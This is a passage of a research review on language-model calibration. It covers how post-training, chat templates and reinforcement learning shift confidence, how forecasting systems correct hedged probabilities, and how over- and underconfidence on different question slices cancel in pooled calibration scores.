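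Part of the effect comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues also tested the instruct version in three pairs of models with a bare question, leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate turns in a conversation. They attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the model's weights, but judging by their own counts, the template seems to matter more than that. LLaMA-3-8B gave 18 high-confidence wrong answers as a base model, 637 as an instruct model with the template, and 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase in that model, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Mistral-7B.

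Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template mattered much less on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Using the probabilities of the answer letters, they measured an average ECE of 6.2 points for six base models, 19.3 for the instruct versions without the template, and 22.0 with it. Post-training raised accuracy in all six, so lower accuracy cannot explain the increase in ECE. The two studies differ in task and in measure, and either difference could explain their different results for the template. In both studies, the instruct models were clearly more overconfident than the base models even without the template.

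### Further training of a released model

Studies that start from a released model have a different baseline because developers have already post-trained the model. Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with no reward for calibration. Average token confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. Yet ECE, averaged over five sets of competition and other maths problems, fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

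To isolate overconfidence, the paper also reports a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. By definition, this measure can never exceed the ECE calculated from the same bins, so its final value of 36.2 is incompatible with the reported final ECE of 24.8. The paper's claim that calibration got worse rests largely on this measure, though the rise in confidence does not depend on it.

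Their proposed remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write a confidence value after its answer. One reward trains the reasoning and the answer for correctness. A separate reward trains the confidence value to match a blend of whether this response was right and what share of the responses sampled for the same problem were right. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 43.5 points in the released model to 12.8, with about the same accuracy as under GRPO. When the researchers removed the separation between the two rewards, ECE was 25.8 points and accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

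*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked DCPO and two similar methods through training. ECE and the Brier score improved, but AUROC got worse, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Fine-tuning the model on calibration before the reinforcement learning prevented the drop in AUROC.

Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same data, starting from the released instruct version of Qwen3-4B. Their seven tasks included reading comprehension, news classification, school maths and trivia. They took confidence from the probability of the chosen label or, for free-form answers, from the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

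| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified instruct model | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both methods did much worse than supervised fine-tuning, but both had a lower ECE than the starting model, Qwen3-4B, and only DPO had a lower AUROC. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the improvement in ECE and attribute it to higher accuracy. Because Qwen3-4B had gone through GRPO before its release, the experiment cannot show how reinforcement learning affects a model that has had none.

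Supervised fine-tuning gave the best calibration here, although in Tülu 3 it was the stage at which high-confidence errors first multiplied. The training data probably explain the difference. Tülu 3 was fine-tuned on a general mixture of examples. Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven tasks they tested, including questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model could learn how often "yes" was the right answer. The resulting ECE of 3.4 points may not hold on other tasks.

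How the errors vary with accuracy matters as well as their average. In the released models, Xie and colleagues found that confidence was close to zero where accuracy was low and close to 100% once accuracy passed a threshold. The errors at the two ends have opposite signs, as in the earlier squared-odds example, so a method that sharpens probabilities can leave a small signed gap if a test contains enough cases from each end.

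Reinforcement learning can also leave useful information in a model's confidence, depending on when researchers measure it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different methods and measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. This measure ranks attempts by confidence but doesn't give the probability that each is correct, so it cannot show overconfidence. Before the copy trained by reinforcement learning began to reason, its confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.32, worse than a coin flip, compared with 0.59 for the original model. After it finished, its confidence was a good guide to which attempts to trust. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% in the copy trained by supervised fine-tuning.

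### Which confidence is too high

The results depend on the kind of confidence and on the starting model. This table gives ECE in percentage points before and after training:

| Study | Confidence measured | Training compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mean token probability | Base to instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.7 | 26.4 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Probability of the answer letter | Base to instruct, average of six models | 6.2 | 22.0 |
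| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Stated percentage | Base to instruct, average of six models | 39.3 | 60.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Probability of a label or "yes" | Released Qwen3-4B to GRPO | 16.3 | 13.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Token probability | Released Qwen3-8B to GRPO | 31.1 | 24.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | Stated confidence | Released Qwen3-8B to GRPO | 43.5 | 37.2 |

ECE rises between a base model and its released version, but falls when researchers train a released model further. These results are compatible, since most of the increase may happen before release. But the later fall shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make ECE worse.

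Base models are known for good calibration because of their token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state a percentage instead, the average ECE was already 39 points. They asked about all four options of each question, only one of which is correct, so a model that rates most options highly gets a very large ECE. Post-training made the stated percentages worse too, but they were poorly calibrated before it.

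Mathematics may be another exception to the good record of base models, but the evidence is weak. Ma and colleagues report an ECE above 30 points for all the "base" models they tested on two sets of competition problems. However, the model they call "base" is the released Qwen3-8B, which Huang and colleagues list as an instruct model. Competition problems are also hard, and overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. The result shows that released models can be badly overconfident before any further training, but not how a purely pre-trained model would do.

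There is also evidence that post-training can affect stated confidence less. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Most of the newer results show the opposite. Token probabilities had the lower ECE in the released Qwen3-8B, and also in the six instruct models on MMLU.

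Post-training may leave a model's internal confidence signal partly intact. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified patterns in the internal activity of base models that correspond to high or low stated confidence. Adding these patterns to the matching instruct models changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. The paper suggests that instruct models may still have the signal but fail to express it faithfully. However, the experiment shows only that the base models' patterns still influence stated confidence, not that they still track whether answers are correct.

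Hedging can cancel overconfidence only if both affect the same measure of confidence. If a model writes "probably" before an answer whose tokens have a probability of 98%, the token probability is still 98%. Finding that a model has become more confident in its tokens and more cautious in its wording therefore doesn't show that the two errors cancel.

There is little evidence on how post-training affects calibration in current frontier models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the GPT-4 report as a notable exception in documenting calibration, and say that later releases did not continue the practice. Outside researchers usually cannot access the base versions of these models, so they cannot compare them with the post-trained versions. They can still test how presenting an answer as the model's own affects its confidence. In GPT-5.2, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this raised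 confidence by 8 points for the probability of "true", 11 for stated percentages and 22 for verbal ratings.

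## Hedging and underconfidence

Hedging is the error that could offset overconfidence from post-training. A system hedges when it gives a probability nearer the middle, or a vaguer or more cautious answer, than its information warrants. Researchers use the word for at least four behaviours, some of which calibration scores don't measure.

### What a calibration score registers

| Behaviour | Example | Effect on a calibration score |
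|---|---|---|
| Probabilities pulled toward 50% | 60% where the evidence warrants 85% | Counts in full as underconfidence |
| Round or middling numbers | "About 70%" for every answer | Counts only as far as the number differs from accuracy |
| Cautious wording | "It is probably Paris" | None, unless someone assigns the phrase a probability |
| Declining to answer | "I don't know" | None, if researchers leave out unanswered questions |

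A pull toward 50% lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, so the errors can cancel in an average. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to ten events that each have an 85% chance of happening and 40% to ten events that each have a 15% chance. The average forecast is 50%, which is also the expected share of events that happen. The error appears when we treat each forecast as an answer, "yes" above 50% and "no" below it. The forecaster is then 60% confident in every answer and right 85% of the time, a signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) of −25 points.

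Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm by itself, since it moves a number by at most 2.5 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces the LifeEval test, in which a model guesses the age at which a person will die and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given number of years. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90.1% of its numbers but had an ECE of only 4.0 points.

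Stated confidence that hardly varies is a bigger problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could match answers to their authors' ages. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 67.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points, and its correlation with correctness was only 0.12. DeepSeek V4's averaged 88.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Three of the other models were more confident when they were wrong. A model whose confidence hardly varies will look calibrated on any test where its accuracy happens to be close to its usual stated confidence.

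Declining to answer can hide both underconfidence and overconfidence. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 72 right. It declines the other 20, although its best guess would have been right on 12 of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) on the answered questions is zero, which doesn't reflect the system's excess caution. If researchers counted each refusal as a best guess with 0% confidence, the ECE would be 12 points. If the system had instead answered all 100 questions with 90% confidence, it would have gotten 84 right and been overconfident by 6 points.

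Researchers often exclude questions that models don't clearly answer, for practical reasons. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and scored 36,427 of 37,575 documents after removing refusals and ambiguous labels. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* lost a much larger share of one set of logic puzzles, with 86 of 230 questions left after cleaning. Missing answers may reflect formatting failures rather than caution, but in either case the score covers only the remaining questions.

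### The AIA Forecaster

The fullest account of hedged probabilities comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. In November 2025 its researchers described a system that estimates the chance of future events, such as election results or moves in financial markets. Several agents, by default copies of OpenAI's o3 model, search the news separately and each produce a probability. A supervisor agent investigates their disagreements, and a formula then pushes the combined forecast away from 50%.

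The formula is there because language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", according to Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) in *AIA Forecaster*. They describe models giving forecasts of about 60% for events with a true probability of about 85%, and 95% for outcomes that are certain. They say the bias "likely" comes from training on human feedback. Changing the prompt did little to remove it.

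The 85% and 60% are illustrative figures, and the report's two example reasoning traces show much less hedging. In one, o3 had to predict whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, started from 62% and settled on 60%. The index did rise, but that doesn't make 60% too low. In the other, about a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years, the model lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge". This is a clear case of hedging, but only by one percentage point.

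The correction raises the odds to a power *α*:

$$\hat p = \frac{p^{\alpha}}{p^{\alpha} + (1-p)^{\alpha}}$$

An *α* of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger *α* moves it away from 50%. The researchers set *α* to √3, about 1.73, a value Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022 for combining forecasts. The researchers chose this value instead of fitting *α* to their own data, to avoid overfitting. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the power 1.73 is about 2.02, so the corrected forecast is 2.02/3.02, or 67%. A forecast of 95% becomes 99.4%.

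The corrected 67% is still far from 85%. A forecast has to start at 73% for the correction to raise it to 85%. So if √3 is roughly the right correction, typical hedging is milder than the report's example suggests.

The report calls this Platt scaling. The usual version of that method also shifts all forecasts up or down, which this one does not, so it amounts to temperature scaling with *T* = 0.58. The researchers compared it with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as the forecast rises. These are the Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting:

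| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | | |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

For the middle column, the researchers scored each question using a correction fitted to all the other questions. The other benchmark was released with Halawi and colleagues' 2024 forecasting system.

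The fixed correction lowered the Brier score by 5.6%, mostly by improving forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. The corrected system scored better than a group of expert human forecasters, who scored 0.1110, though the difference could have been due to chance. The improvement from the correction is good evidence that the uncorrected forecasts were too close to 50%, because no rescaling improves the expected score of a forecaster that is already calibrated.

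The right size for the correction is much less certain. Isotonic regression gained 0.0043 when the researchers fitted it on the same benchmark but only 0.0006 when they fitted it on the other. Platt scaling lost about half its gain in the same comparison. The amount of hedging probably differs between sets of questions, although some of the loss may come from fitting noise.

### Whether hedging words track confidence

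Words such as "probably" help a reader only if a model uses them when it is less sure. Liu and Cohan found that the phrases used by all 13 models, including GPT-5, predicted the models' internal confidence less well on a different set of questions. Across 11 sets of questions, the average error was 8 to 16 points within a set and 12 to 29 points between sets, depending on the model.

The order of the phrases looked more stable. In 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between the rankings on different question sets was at least 0.68. But much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. Removing the unhedged answers lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. In most models, the presence of a hedge is informative, but the choice of phrase adds little.

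Small errors on this test can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, yet its phrases all went with nearly the same internal confidence, and the order of those phrases by confidence changed between question sets. The test also uses the consistency of repeated answers as its standard, not their correctness, so a model that always repeats the same wrong answer and never hedges would do well. Post-trained models often repeat their confident errors.

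Readers interpret the same wording differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each answer as a distribution of probabilities, which it estimates by using language models in place of readers. The method then adjusts the distribution's average to match accuracy and has another model rewrite the answer with hedging phrases of the right strength. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for fitting. The improvement shows that cautious wording can be corrected much like a numerical confidence score, but the correction depends on how closely the language models' interpretations match those of real readers.

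### Underconfidence in newer models

Some frontier models give confidence values below their accuracy. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the author of a text and to give their best answer even when unsure, which limits the problem of missing answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 27.0% of the time with an average confidence of 17.5%, a signed gap of −9.5 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5.4% of the time with an average confidence of 42.8%, a gap of +37.4 points. Fable's low confidence values were still useful, since it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

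On longer tasks, recent results show overconfidence instead. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict, from the descriptions alone, whether they would complete two sets of command-line tasks. All of them were too optimistic on both sets, by 13 to 41 points. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), frontier models that searched for evidence to answer questions routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence but were right far less often. Frontier models are therefore not underconfident in general, and no single figure for hedging would apply to all their uses.

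A model's confidence ratings may look varied and cautious without reflecting what it knows. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave eight models misleading information that conflicted with their knowledge and had them rate their confidence, with 5 as the highest rating. Claude gave a 5 in only 54 to 56% of cases, while Gemini did so in 91%. Under one set of instructions, Claude was more likely to accept the misleading information when its confidence was low. Under instructions that appealed to its own knowledge, it often accepted the information with high confidence. These two relationships cancelled out in the pooled results. The paper calls this "performance of calibration without calibration", because the ratings varied with the instructions and not with the model's knowledge.

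### What causes the hedging

The AIA report does not test its claim that training on human feedback causes hedging. Testing it would require forecasts from the same model before and after the training. The reward models that Leng and colleagues examined gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, which is evidence against the claim. Several other explanations fit the forecasting results at least as well.

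Averaging forecasts is the simplest cause of underconfidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a different clue that is three times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Each correctly says 75%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. The average of the two forecasts is therefore 15 points too low, even though neither forecaster hedged, and squaring its odds corrects it exactly. Occasional stray forecasts have a similar effect when the other forecasts are near 0% or 100%. For example, nine forecasts of 98% and one of 50% average 93%.

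The researchers tested the √3 correction on averages of ten forecasts from the AIA Forecaster's agents, which search separately and may find different evidence. They also tried a range of corrections on the human experts' combined forecast, which was the median of about eight people's forecasts. The best value of *α* was 1.72 for the experts and 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Reinforcement learning can't be why the experts' forecasts need correction. The AIA Forecaster's higher value might reflect extra hedging by the model, but both values are uncertain because they come from only 498 questions.

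A follow-up study also favours the averaging explanation. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer questions from the same benchmark. They obtained these Brier scores:

| GPT-5.1 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.1517 |
| Single forecast, corrected with √3 | 0.1542 |
| Average of ten forecasts, uncorrected | 0.1417 |

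The paper describes the corrected forecasts as averages in one place, but the correction started from the single-forecast score of 0.1517. If GPT-5.1 had hedged as much as √3 implies, moving its single forecasts closer to 0 or 1 would have improved them. A weaker correction might still have helped, so the model may have hedged somewhat. Unlike hedging, random variation between runs makes single forecasts too extreme for the information behind them, which is one reason averaging helps. Yuan and colleagues changed both the model and the questions, and their prompt told the model that scoring would penalize overconfidence. They did not report the result of applying the same correction to the average of the same ten forecasts, which would have been the decisive comparison.

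Missing information explains why a forecast is close to 50%, but not why it is miscalibrated. A forecaster with little evidence should give 60% to events that a better-informed one would put at 85%. If 60% of those events happen, the forecaster is calibrated, though its resolution is low. The AIA Forecaster also did not move toward 50% when it had less information. On 64 prediction-market questions, its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. A forecast between 50% and the true chance has an expected score of 0.25 or lower, so a score of 0.3609 means that many forecasts without search were too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%, although the final correction may have made this worse.

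LifeEval offers another check, because official US life tables give the true chance that each guess is right and the questions don't require recent news. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses had an average 54.0% chance of being right, but its average confidence was 49.8%, so it was underconfident by 4.2 points. The six chat models were all overconfident on average, by between 5 and 27 points. All eleven models in the study had gone through post-training, so post-training evidently doesn't make every model more cautious. These averages may hide larger errors in opposite directions, since models tend to be underconfident on easy questions.

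Language models may also have learned their caution from human writing, in which round numbers and careful qualifications are common. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* links the models' rounding to imitation of humans. The correction that suited the expert forecasters is equally consistent with imitation and with averaging. If imitation is the cause, a model should already hedge before any training on human feedback.

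Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same questions and evidence to a base model and its post-trained version, then finding the *α* that most improves each set of forecasts. For the base model, they could read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of asking for a number.

| Explanation | Comparison | Expected best *α* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Single forecasts before and after the training | Near 1 before, above 1 after |
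| Averaging | Single forecasts and averages of the same forecasts | Near 1 for single forecasts, above 1 for averages |
| Imitation of human caution | Single forecasts from the base model | Already above 1 |
| Missing information | Single forecasts with and without relevant news | Near 1 in both cases |

More than one of these could be true at once, in which case *α* would rise in steps.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) show how strongly the reward in training can affect a model's use of probabilities. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on 7,076 questions about events whose outcomes were known, then tested it on 965 others. The released model had an ECE of 11.0 points on individual forecasts, so averaging cannot be the cause of the error. After training, the model gave low probabilities much more often,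 and only 28.5% of the test events happened. The released model had therefore given low probabilities too rarely, which could mean a pull toward 50% or a general lean toward "yes".

Turtel and colleagues compared five rewards, each highest, on average, when the model reports its true estimate. The final expected calibration error still ranged from 4.3 points with a logarithmic reward to 9.5 with one that gives most weight to forecasts near 50%. Each main result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance. But if rewards that all favour honest probabilities can lead to such different calibration, human approval, which need not favour honest probabilities, could plausibly make a model either overconfident or underconfident.

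A small calculation shows how one training process could do both. Suppose raters dislike a forecast in proportion to the *k*-th power of its distance from the outcome. For an event with true chance *p*, a forecast *f* receives the least dislike when

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

At *k* = 2 this is the Brier score, and the best forecast is the true chance. At *k* = 3, raters penalize large misses more heavily, and the best forecast takes the square root of the odds, so a true chance of 80% becomes a forecast of 67%. At *k* = 1.5, they are more lenient about large misses, and the best forecast squares the odds, so 80% becomes 94%. The same raters might be strict about a badly wrong prediction and lenient about a confident trivia answer. A model trained on their ratings would then hedge on forecasts and be overconfident on trivia. Whether real raters behave this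 way is unknown, and they seldom know how a forecast turned out when they rate it.

Training could also produce both errors without treating the tasks differently. A model that learns to report roughly the same confidence for every question will be overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others, like the hypothetical system that reported 80% for both maths and history.

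## Opposite errors on different questions

Researchers have found several real systems in which errors on some questions cancel out errors on others. They usually find them by dividing a test into groups, such as subjects, tasks, levels of difficulty or groups found by an algorithm, and measuring calibration in each one.

### Subjects and tasks

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) gives an early demonstration with a language model. Li and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On a mix of five subjects, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2 points, but its ECE was higher on each subject alone, including about 7 points on virology. Across all of MMLU, the pooled ECE was also lower than that of most individual subjects. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in some subjects offsetting underconfidence in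 others.

Part of the difference is probably noise. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, and ECE comes out too high on small samples. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values are spread evenly between 50% and 100% would show an ECE of about 10 points on 100 questions, 3 points on 1,000 and 1 point on 10,000. The pooled ECE would therefore be lower than most of the subjects' ECEs even if the model were perfectly calibrated on every subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their MMLU curves jagged, and say that a second test with larger samples, XNLI, confirms the finding. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and covers ten genres in 15 languages.

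The paper also shows that thresholds and corrections based on pooled data can fail on slices of that data. Suppose a developer accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, chosen so that 90% of the accepted answers are right. For Google's PaLM2-Large, a threshold chosen on all of MMLU reached that target in only 64% of slices, which were random mixtures of subjects. Correcting the model's confidence with the pooled curve raised the slices' average ECE from 6.3 to 8.2 points, although the same correction helped on XNLI. The paper's own method trains a second model to predict the right correction for a slice from 20 of its unlabelled questions. This met the 90% target in 85% of slices.

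*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) reports a more recent case with larger samples. Zuse is a family of three models that answer questions about a text by giving each listed answer a probability, without writing any text. On 20,044 questions from 11 sources, the largest model had a pooled ECE of 1.6 points, but its ECE averaged 3.5 points when calculated within each source. The signed gap ranged from −7.1 to +9.1 points across sources. The model was overconfident on general knowledge and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical.

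The two smaller Zuse models erred in the same directions. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results aren't independent because all three models answered the same questions. Temperature scaling could not fix both errors, because a single temperature makes all of a model's probabilities either more extreme or less extreme. The fitted temperature reduced the error in only seven of the 11 sources. The best temperatures for individual sources ranged from about 0.25, which makes probabilities much more extreme, to 2.5, which makes them much less extreme.

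### Finding groups without labels

Questions are easy to group by subject or source because those labels already exist. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar look for miscalibrated groups that have no label. They estimate a "miscalibration field", which is the true chance of being right minus the confidence at every possible input. This is *g*(*x*) from the definition of compensating errors with the sign reversed.

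Nobody can observe *g*(*x*) for a single question, because a question has only one outcome. The method therefore averages the differences between confidence and outcome over similar questions:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(\text{conf}_i-y_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-d(x,x_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if answer *i* was right and 0 if it was wrong, *d* is the distance between two questions, and *σ* sets how quickly a question's weight falls with distance. If the answers to 20 close neighbours have an average confidence of 80% and 12 of those answers are right, the estimate is +20 points.

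The hard part is deciding which questions are similar. If a neighbourhood mixes questions on which the model is overconfident with ones on which it is underconfident, the errors average to near zero and stay hidden. The researchers start from the model's internal activity after it has read a question, and train a small network that rearranges the questions to maximise the average of *ĝ*(*x*)². This favours neighbourhoods whose errors have the same sign. Without this training, the internal activity mostly revealed general overconfidence.

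On the constructed three-cluster data described earlier, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. In a second constructed dataset, the errors rose and fell in waves across the inputs. The method recovered most of these patterns and did worst when the errors were small and changed sign over short distances.

They then applied it to 12 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairs. Three datasets contain multiple-choice questions: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and the medical exam set MedMCQA. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. For each pair, the researchers formed two slices of the test questions, one where the model was overconfident by an estimated 5 points or more and one where it was underconfident by that much. They compared the worse slice with the whole test,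 using a version of ECE that smooths over confidence values instead of binning them.

In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse slice had an error at least 6 points above the overall figure. That slice contained 41% of the test questions on average. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the difference was 12.4 points, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 13.6. For the three Qwen3 models on MedMCQA, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

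All 12 were base models, so such differences can arise without post-training. The researchers chose base models because their confidence values are more spread out. The study doesn't show whether post-training increases or reduces the differences.

Some of the 18 pairs may not be cases of cancellation, because a slice can also be much worse than the average when the rest of the test is well calibrated. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of dilution in a system that predicts early whether an AI agent will complete its task. The system's pooled gap for one type of prediction was 1.7 points, while three combinations of task and prediction had gaps of 10.5 to 14.2 points. The pooled figures were low because they averaged over many combinations with small gaps.

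Comparing the average signed gap with the average size of the gaps can separate dilution from cancellation. If one slice in ten is overconfident by 14 points and the others are perfectly calibrated, both averages are 1.4 points. If half the slices have gaps of +15 points and half have gaps of −15, the average signed gap is 0 but the average size is 15. Apart from noise, any difference between the two averages is error that has cancelled.

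In HH-RLHF, confidence is the probability that the first response is the preferred one. A model that is too sure of its choice will therefore give the first response too high a probability when it favours that response, and too low a probability when it favours the second. The method would label the first case overconfident and the second underconfident, although the model is overconfident in its choice in both. Eleven of the 18 pairs come from the multiple-choice datasets, where confidence always refers to the model's own answer.

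### The hard-easy effect

Opposite errors can also appear when questions differ only in difficulty. In LifeEval, the test in which models guess how long a person will live, the required precision varies and life tables give the true chance of success. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports these averages for its 11 models:

| The guess must be within | Stated confidence | True chance | Gap |
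|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it since the 1970s.

The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Suppose a model has only a rough sense of how hard a question is. If it had no sense of difficulty at all, its best policy would be to give every question the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. With a rough sense, it should move part of the way from that average toward the true chance. Its confidence will then be too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest. If *c* is the accuracy at which the errors change sign and *b* is how many points confidence rises for each point of true chance, then

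$$\text{conf}=c+b\,(p-c),\qquad \text{gap}=(1-b)(c-p)$$

A line through the two LifeEval averages gives *b* = 0.56 and *c* = 66%. On this line, a set of questions with an average true chance of 66% would have a signed gap of zero, because the errors on the hard questions would cancel those on the easy ones.

This explanation requires only one fault, confidence that changes too little with difficulty. The effect is therefore well-documented evidence that errors cancel between questions, but not of two opposing biases such as post-training overconfidence and hedging. Across all the study's question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and the paper concludes that difficulty explains only part of that overconfidence.

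The models tested on LifeEval had information about difficulty, because the prompts state the required precision, but they made too little use of it. Similarly, in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, the models could identify the very hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success rates.

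The effect varies greatly between models. The LifeEval study measured how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that it doesn't grow, and a slope of 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05. However, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's answers showed clear signs of recalling the life tables. GPT-o3 also often used them. Its slope was 0.19 overall but 0.41 on the 36 questions where it showed no sign of doing so. The low slopes may therefore overstate how well these models judge difficulty on unfamiliar questions.

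The other question sets in the study show how far one model's errors can differ between tests. These are signed gaps in percentage points:

| Model | LSAT logic puzzles | True-or-false trivia | Science questions | SAT reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +49.5 | +8.0 | −4.9 | −13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +39.1 | +12.4 | −4.8 | −13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +29.0 | +10.0 | −10.5 | −21.9 |
| GPT-o3 | −15.0 | −3.5 | −15.4 | −22.1 |

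Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have a signed gap of almost zero on a test with one logic puzzle for every three reading questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42% right and was very overconfident, while GPT-o3 got 97% right and was underconfident. Only 86 puzzles remained after cleaning, but these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

Sorting slices by measured accuracy can create a false hard-easy effect. A model will look overconfident on slices where its accuracy is low by chance, and underconfident on slices where it is high by chance. LifeEval avoids this problem because it measures difficulty from the life tables, not from the models' answers.

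### Splitting the error by direction

GPT-o3's average confidence on LifeEval was 54.1%, and the average chance that its guesses were right was 54.2%. To find out whether larger errors cancelled, we can apply the split by Berta and colleagues to binned ECE. The two parts add up to the ECE and differ by the signed gap:

$$\text{over}=\frac{\text{ECE}+\text{gap}}{2},\qquad \text{under}=\frac{\text{ECE}-\text{gap}}{2}$$

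Applied to four of the models on LifeEval, this gives the following results in percentage points:

| Model | Signed gap | ECE | Overconfident part | Underconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | +26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0 |

GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same ECE, but errors cancel only in GPT-o3. Its average confidence matches its average accuracy because overconfidence at some confidence levels offsets underconfidence at others. The amount that cancels is small, about 1.4 points in each direction.

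Claude Haiku 3's slope of about 1 implies that it was underconfident by roughly 8 points on the easiest questions, where the true chance was about 92%, yet splitting its error by direction appears to show no underconfidence. It gave hard and easy questions similar confidence, so they fell into the same bins, where the much larger overconfidence outweighed the underconfidence. Finding cancellation between questions with the same confidence requires slices, because splitting by direction only finds cancellation between confidence levels.

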